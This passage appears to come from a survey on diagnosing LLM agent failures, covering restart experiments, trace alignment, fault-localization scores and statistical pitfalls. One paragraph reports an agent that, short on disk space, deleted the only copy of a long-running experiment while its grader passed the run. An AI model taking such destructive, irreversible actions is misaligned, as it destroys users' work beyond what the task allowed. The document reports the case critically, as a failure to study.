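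The restart results are less informative for this agent. Restarting at the measured point raised success only from 0.45 to 0.50. On failed runs alone, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 24% and 26% when restarting at the steps labeled by the two GPT-6 judges. The agent was slow, and 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, so losing the chance of success was nearly the same as running out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave ten runs the full step allowance at every point, the decisive step came later in all ten.

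### Predicting the value instead of measuring it

The procedure takes 331 continuations for one run, or 276 without the extra ones for testing labels. That is too many to be practical for deciding whether to restart the run. Starting the search from GPT-6.1 Sol's label reduced the 276 only to 255, because the label seldom fell on a large drop in the chance of success.

Several papers propose substitutes that need less computation. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) has a language model directly predict the prefix value after a given action, which is the probability that the task will succeed within the remaining steps if the agent takes that action and then carries on as usual. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives each step a learned reward and treats the step with the lowest reward as the decisive error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) still runs the agent, but only to let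 it choose again at selected steps, and measures how the results shift. When steps interact, it divides the responsibility among them by *Shapley values*, which average a step's effect over the different orders in which one could change the steps.

*DeFA* (2026) uses a judge to assess whether a correct alternative was available at a step and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. This compares the agent's action with a good one rather than with what the agent usually does, so it could identify a mistake that the agent makes every time. However, the judge only predicts the outcome of the alternative and does not test it.

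Predictions of success from the early part of a trace have been poor so far. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. It paired successful and failed runs of the same task and measured how often a predictor gave the successful run the higher score. After 20,000 tokens, simple statistics of the agent's actions and a small trained language model were each right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The trained model's result was based on 32,406 runs, so a small sample doesn't explain it.

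Such predictors can score well when the pairs come from different tasks. A predictor that used only each task's success rate scored 97% over all pairs but exactly 50% on pairs from the same task. It separated hard tasks from easy ones, but that doesn't help decide whether to start a fresh run, because the task would be just as hard.

Srinivasan and colleagues also compared restarting with continuing, under 224 combinations of agent, token limit and stopping rule. In 216 of them, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks. Restarting the less promising half of runs after 20,000 tokens solved 20.7%, because the new runs had fewer tokens left and had to explore the project again.

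This doesn't necessarily conflict with the early drops that Shen and colleagues measured. In the matplotlib run, the agent lost its chance when it turned to the wrong class, but only a reader who knew where the bug was could have seen that at the time. The value can fall without leaving a sign that a monitor that uses little compute would recognize.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) had more success by changing what a restart keeps. It used the same model and scaffold as Shen and colleagues' main agent, with a small model monitoring each run from step 20 onward. At its most aggressive setting, the monitor stopped about 194 of 500 runs, about 80 of which would have succeeded.

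- Starting again from nothing rescued about 23 failing runs and lost about 22 successful ones. Overall success rose from 66.6% to 66.8%.
- Starting again with the option of reusing the old code changes, but none of the old reasoning, rescued about 33 and lost about 7. Success rose to 71.8%.

The second method used 44% more tokens than running without a monitor, while the first used 18% more, so some of the second method's advantage may come from the extra tokens. The result still suggests that the wrong idea in a failing run does more harm than the code written so far, and that a controller can discard the idea and keep the code.

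### What a first-mistake label is good for

A good judge's label is a better place to start reading than a random step. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of a GPT-6 judge's label and 14% within one step of the person's, compared with 4% for a random step. Labels are also cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers for the main agent cost $4.10 in total, including repeated passes.

First-mistake labels can also help choose between finished runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* trained a small model called Scout on these labels and had it pick the best of several runs of the same task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. A label that comes too late to save a run can still help train a model for this task, because the model only has to recognize bad runs after they finish.

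Some mistakes do not lower the value. In a run from the same paper, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader passed the run. By that grader's standard, the deletion may have raised the agent's chance of success, so a curve could rise at the most damaging step.

A mistake can deserve a developer's attention even if the agent usually recovers from it. If an agent keeps editing the wrong file, noticing and starting over, its chance of success may hardly change, but each wrong edit wastes time and money. Labeling these mistakes can help the developer spot the pattern.

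## What does comparing many traces of the same task show?

Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of continuations to measure where one failed run lost its chance of success. Comparing complete runs takes less computation, and a tester may already have those runs from measuring the success rate. The tester keeps every trace and looks for what the failed runs did differently from the successful ones.

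Comparing a failed trace with a successful one makes missing steps easier to spot. For example, the refund agent's refusal trace lacks a policy lookup, which is obvious when it is read beside a successful run. *AgentFixer* (2026), a paper on recommending fixes for agents, had GPT-4o diagnose failures with and without a successful trace of the same task. In two cases, without the successful trace, GPT-4o gave a very general description and missed the underlying problem.

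The method needs tasks with mixed results, which Shen and colleagues found on only 45 of their 150.

### Turning traces into comparable sequences

Two runs almost never use exactly the same words, so the tester first reduces each trace to a sequence of standard actions. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses nine types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, and records the target and effect of each. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses 13 symbols that combine an action with its result, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different symbols.

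The level of detail used to describe actions affects what the comparison can find. Two runs that search for different things look identical if every search counts as the same action, but almost nothing matches if the exact wording counts. Wang and colleagues, who built the diagnosis tool TrajAudit, also object that sequences of actions leave out the agent's written reasoning, where a coding agent's mistake often shows first.

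Next, the tester aligns the sequences. Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the booking, looks up the policy, pays and replies. Another opens the customer's profile first and then does the same four things. The tester would find no matches by comparing the runs position by position, but aligning them matches the four shared steps and leaves the profile lookup as an extra step.

A common method finds the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of actions that appears in both runs in the same order. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be its length for the first *i* actions of one run and the first *j* of the other. Then:

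- if action *i* matches action *j*, *L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1;
- otherwise, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1).

The software fills in a table of these values, starting from zero, then works backward through it to find which actions pair up. The unpaired actions are the differences between the traces.

### Where two runs first differ

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe studied an agent that answers questions by searching product documentation. They ran the agent ten times on each of 739 questions, with the same model, tools, documents and settings. The agent found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. A single run found it 61.5% of the time.

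To find where the runs diverged, they compared every pair of runs of the same question, which makes 45 pairs per question:

1. A language model judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. In 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, they didn't.
2. For each of these pairs, software aligned the traces and compared the document collections, the searches and the reasoning at each step.
3. It compared the wording of searches by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. "Refund rules delayed flight" and "delayed flight refund policy" share three of four words and score 0.75. A score below 0.40 counted as a difference.
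4. It assigned the pair to the first difference it found.

| First difference | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Differences in how many searches the agent launched at once in its first round accounted for nearly half of the first row, or 20.1% of all pairs. For example, when asked about a product's administrative and usage reports, the agent launched four searches in one run and three in another.

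Gupta and colleagues call search planning the main cause of inconsistency, but the first difference between two runs need not be what makes their answers differ. They excluded the pairs whose answers agreed. If the number of searches differed just as often in those pairs, it would not explain why answers change. Some of the differences look harmless. In one pair, the agent wrote "Let me search the documentation" in one run and nothing in the other, and this counted as a difference in reasoning. Of the 3,555 pairs in the search category, 823 had only small differences in wording, with no single step where the runs clearly diverged.

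A few unstable questions can also contribute a large share of the percentages, because a single odd answer among ten runs produces nine pairs with different answers. The answers in a pair differ, but they aren't necessarily one right and one wrong, so the table doesn't show what makes the agent fail.

Other studies also find that runs diverge early, but early agreement between runs barely predicts the outcome. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first differences came within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and tested whether agreement between runs at step 2 predicted a correct majority answer. The predictions scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

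A tester can check whether a difference between traces matters by measuring how often it occurs when neither run fails. Shu and colleagues compared two coding scaffolds, both using GPT-5.4. On tasks where one succeeded and the other failed, their choice of files differed noticeably 95.0% of the time. The figure was 93.0% in a wider comparison not limited to failures, so this difference was almost useless as a sign of failure. With Claude Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, which makes the difference a possible clue to failure. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured this background variation before studying the effect of corrupted inputs. It ran 20 tasks five times each with clean inputs and found that the typical pair of traces had the same structure.

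### Which actions go with failure

A tester can also compare all the runs at once to find actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The idea comes from *spectrum-based fault localization*, a method for finding faults in ordinary software. Programmers run many tests and record which lines of code each one executes. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are the most suspicious.

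For a given action, let *F* be the number of failed runs that contain it, *S* the number of successful runs that contain it, and *N* the total number of failed runs. A widely used formula, named Ochiai, gives

suspicion = *F* / √(*N* × (*F* + *S*)).

Suppose the refund agent handles the same request 20 times and fails in 8 of them:

| Event in the trace | Failed runs (of 8) | Successful runs (of 12) | Suspicion |
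|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking | 8 | 12 | 0.63 |
| Looks up the policy | 2 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Policy tool times out | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Concludes that "non-refundable" rules out a refund | 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Sends a refusal | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |

The formula is the geometric mean of the share of failed runs that contain the action (*F*/*N*) and the failure rate among all runs that contain it (*F*/(*F* + *S*)). The first share alone would give the booking lookup a perfect score, because every run contains it. An action that occurred only once, in a failed run, would get a perfect score from the failure rate alone, but the formula gives it 0.35.

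The policy lookup scores low because it is more common in successful runs. To find a missing step, the tester has to score its absence. Six failed runs and one successful run lack the lookup, so its absence scores 0.80.

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, brought this method to systems of several agents. Their tool, FAMAS, reruns each failed task 20 times. A language model turns the logs into triples of agent, action and resulting state, and groups triples that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each triple in the original failed run:

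score = *α* × *K* × (1 + *β*) × (1 + *γ*).

- *K* is the ordinary average of the two shares in the Ochiai formula, adjusted so that a run counts for less if it repeats the action many times.
- *β* is the share of the agent's actions that are this one.
- *γ* is the share of the runs involving that agent in which it takes this action.
- *α* rises with the number of times the action occurs in the failed run under diagnosis. It is 1 for one occurrence and, by the published formula, about 7.6 for two.

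They tested FAMAS on the 184 failed runs of Who&When:

| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 51.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o judges one step at a time | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| Ochiai formula on the reruns | 54.3% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% |

FAMAS did best, but it took 105 minutes per failure on average, and much of its advantage may come from favoring repeated actions. With *α* at 7.6, an action that occurs twice in the failed run will usually outrank one that occurs once, whatever happened in the successful runs. That helps with agents stuck in a loop. It may also make the test easier, since a triple that covers several steps of a log is more likely to include the labeled one. FAMAS found the right action 41.4% of the time on the hand-designed systems, whose logs are longer, and 23.8% of the time on the algorithm-generated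 ones, where guessing gets about 19%.

If all the reruns fail, the method has no successful runs to compare them with. Every action then has *S* = 0, and the formula ranks the agent's most frequent actions highest. Another classic formula, Tarantula, found the right action only 2.2% of the time, which Ge and colleagues attribute to a lack of successful runs.

The same group later tested whether suspicious actions could be used to improve "skills", written guides that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*). They ran each task three times per round and added up the counts over several tasks. An action that caused an error counted as evidence of failure even if the agent recovered and the run succeeded. A language model then looked for the instructions behind the ten most suspicious actions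 and rewrote those instructions. On tasks not used in the rewriting, the success rate rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. A rival method that didn't use suspicion scores reached 89.4%, so most of the gain probably came from revising the guides rather than from the scores.

### Testing many features at once

Traces can be compared on many features, including which actions occur, where in the trace they occur, how often, and how long they take. If the airline tests 50 features at the 5% significance level and none is related to failure, an average of 2.5 will still look significant by chance.

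Mehtiyev and Assunção provide a real example, using features of tasks instead of steps. They compared 90 features between 12 coding tasks that no agent had solved and 25 that every agent had solved. Five features differed significantly at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 4.5 on average. The two strongest differences, both in measures of how many tests the repair had to satisfy, had p-values of about 0.001 or less and are probably real. The other three, with p-values from 0.003 to 0.025, are doubtful.

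The remedy is a stricter limit on p-values. Holm's correction suits a tester who wants to avoid even one false finding. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure suits a first search, because it accepts some false findings but limits their expected share. With *m* features, it compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 5% × *k*/*m* and keeps every feature up to the last one that meets its limit. For the 90 features, the second limit is 0.0011 and the third is 0.0017, so the procedure keeps only the two features with the smallest p-values.

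Stricter limits require more runs. In the refund example, the wrong conclusion about "non-refundable" has a p-value of 0.004 by Fisher's exact test. If it were one of 50 features tested, it would fail Holm's correction, which requires a p-value of about 0.001 or lower. With 40 runs in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.00002. The airline could also avoid the need for a correction by using the first 20 runs to choose one suspicious action and 20 new runs to test only that action.

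### Long runs and hard tasks

Pooling different tasks can reverse a result. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents that each attempted the same 500 tasks once. When they pooled each agent's runs across tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. They then compared runs within each of the 416 tasks that some agents had solved and others hadn't. In this comparison, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer in 63% of the tasks.

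Agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail at them more often, so pooling runs across tasks can make failed runs look longer than successful ones even when they are shorter on each task. Suppose successful runs take 20 steps and failed ones 15 on an easy task, and 60 and 50 on a hard one. If the agent runs each task equally often and succeeds 90% of the time on the easy task and 10% on the hard one, the pooled averages are 24 steps for successes and 46.5 for failures.

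*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that failed traces were longer in every dataset it examined and tended to cycle through the same few states. On one dataset, a rule that flagged heavy cycling was right 95.6% of the time. Without a comparison of traces from the same task, it isn't clear whether such a rule detects failing runs or just hard tasks.

Comparing runs within a task removes this problem but can introduce a second one if the runs come from different agents. The agents that solve a hard task are mostly the better ones, and they may take more steps by habit. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 traces, found that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in consistently different ways. So the longer successful runs in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data don't show that an agent would do better by taking more steps.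 Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task, then combining the results over many tasks, avoids the second problem. Their data doesn't allow this comparison because each agent attempted each task only once.

### Causes and consequences of failure

In the refund example, the most suspicious event, sending a refusal, had a perfect score because it was the failure itself. Less obvious features can also correlate with failure without causing it. An agent that has already gone wrong may repeat searches, undo its edits or run out of steps. Half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues labeled showed no visible sign of failure until around step 16, long after the typical decisive error. Anything a tester measures after that error may be a consequence of it.

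The remedy is to compare only the steps before the same early cutoff in every trace. This excludes consequences that appear later in the run, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Among the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, those that read more code before their first edit succeeded more often. An agent with Claude 3 Opus typically edited at once and solved 15% of tasks, while one with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9 and solved nearly 80%. The newer model is also far better at programming, so telling the older one to wait before editing might achieve little.

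A difference that passes all these checks still needs to be tested by changing the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* describes such a test on ordinary desktop tasks. A language model compared successful and failed runs of each task and wrote a plan, which the agent then received in new runs of the task. The share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 57.6% to 61.8% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 43.5% for Kimi 2.5, but fell from 67.3% to 63.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans left out part of what its successful runs had done, because Claude often worked by writing code and the comparing model had trouble seeing the code's effects.
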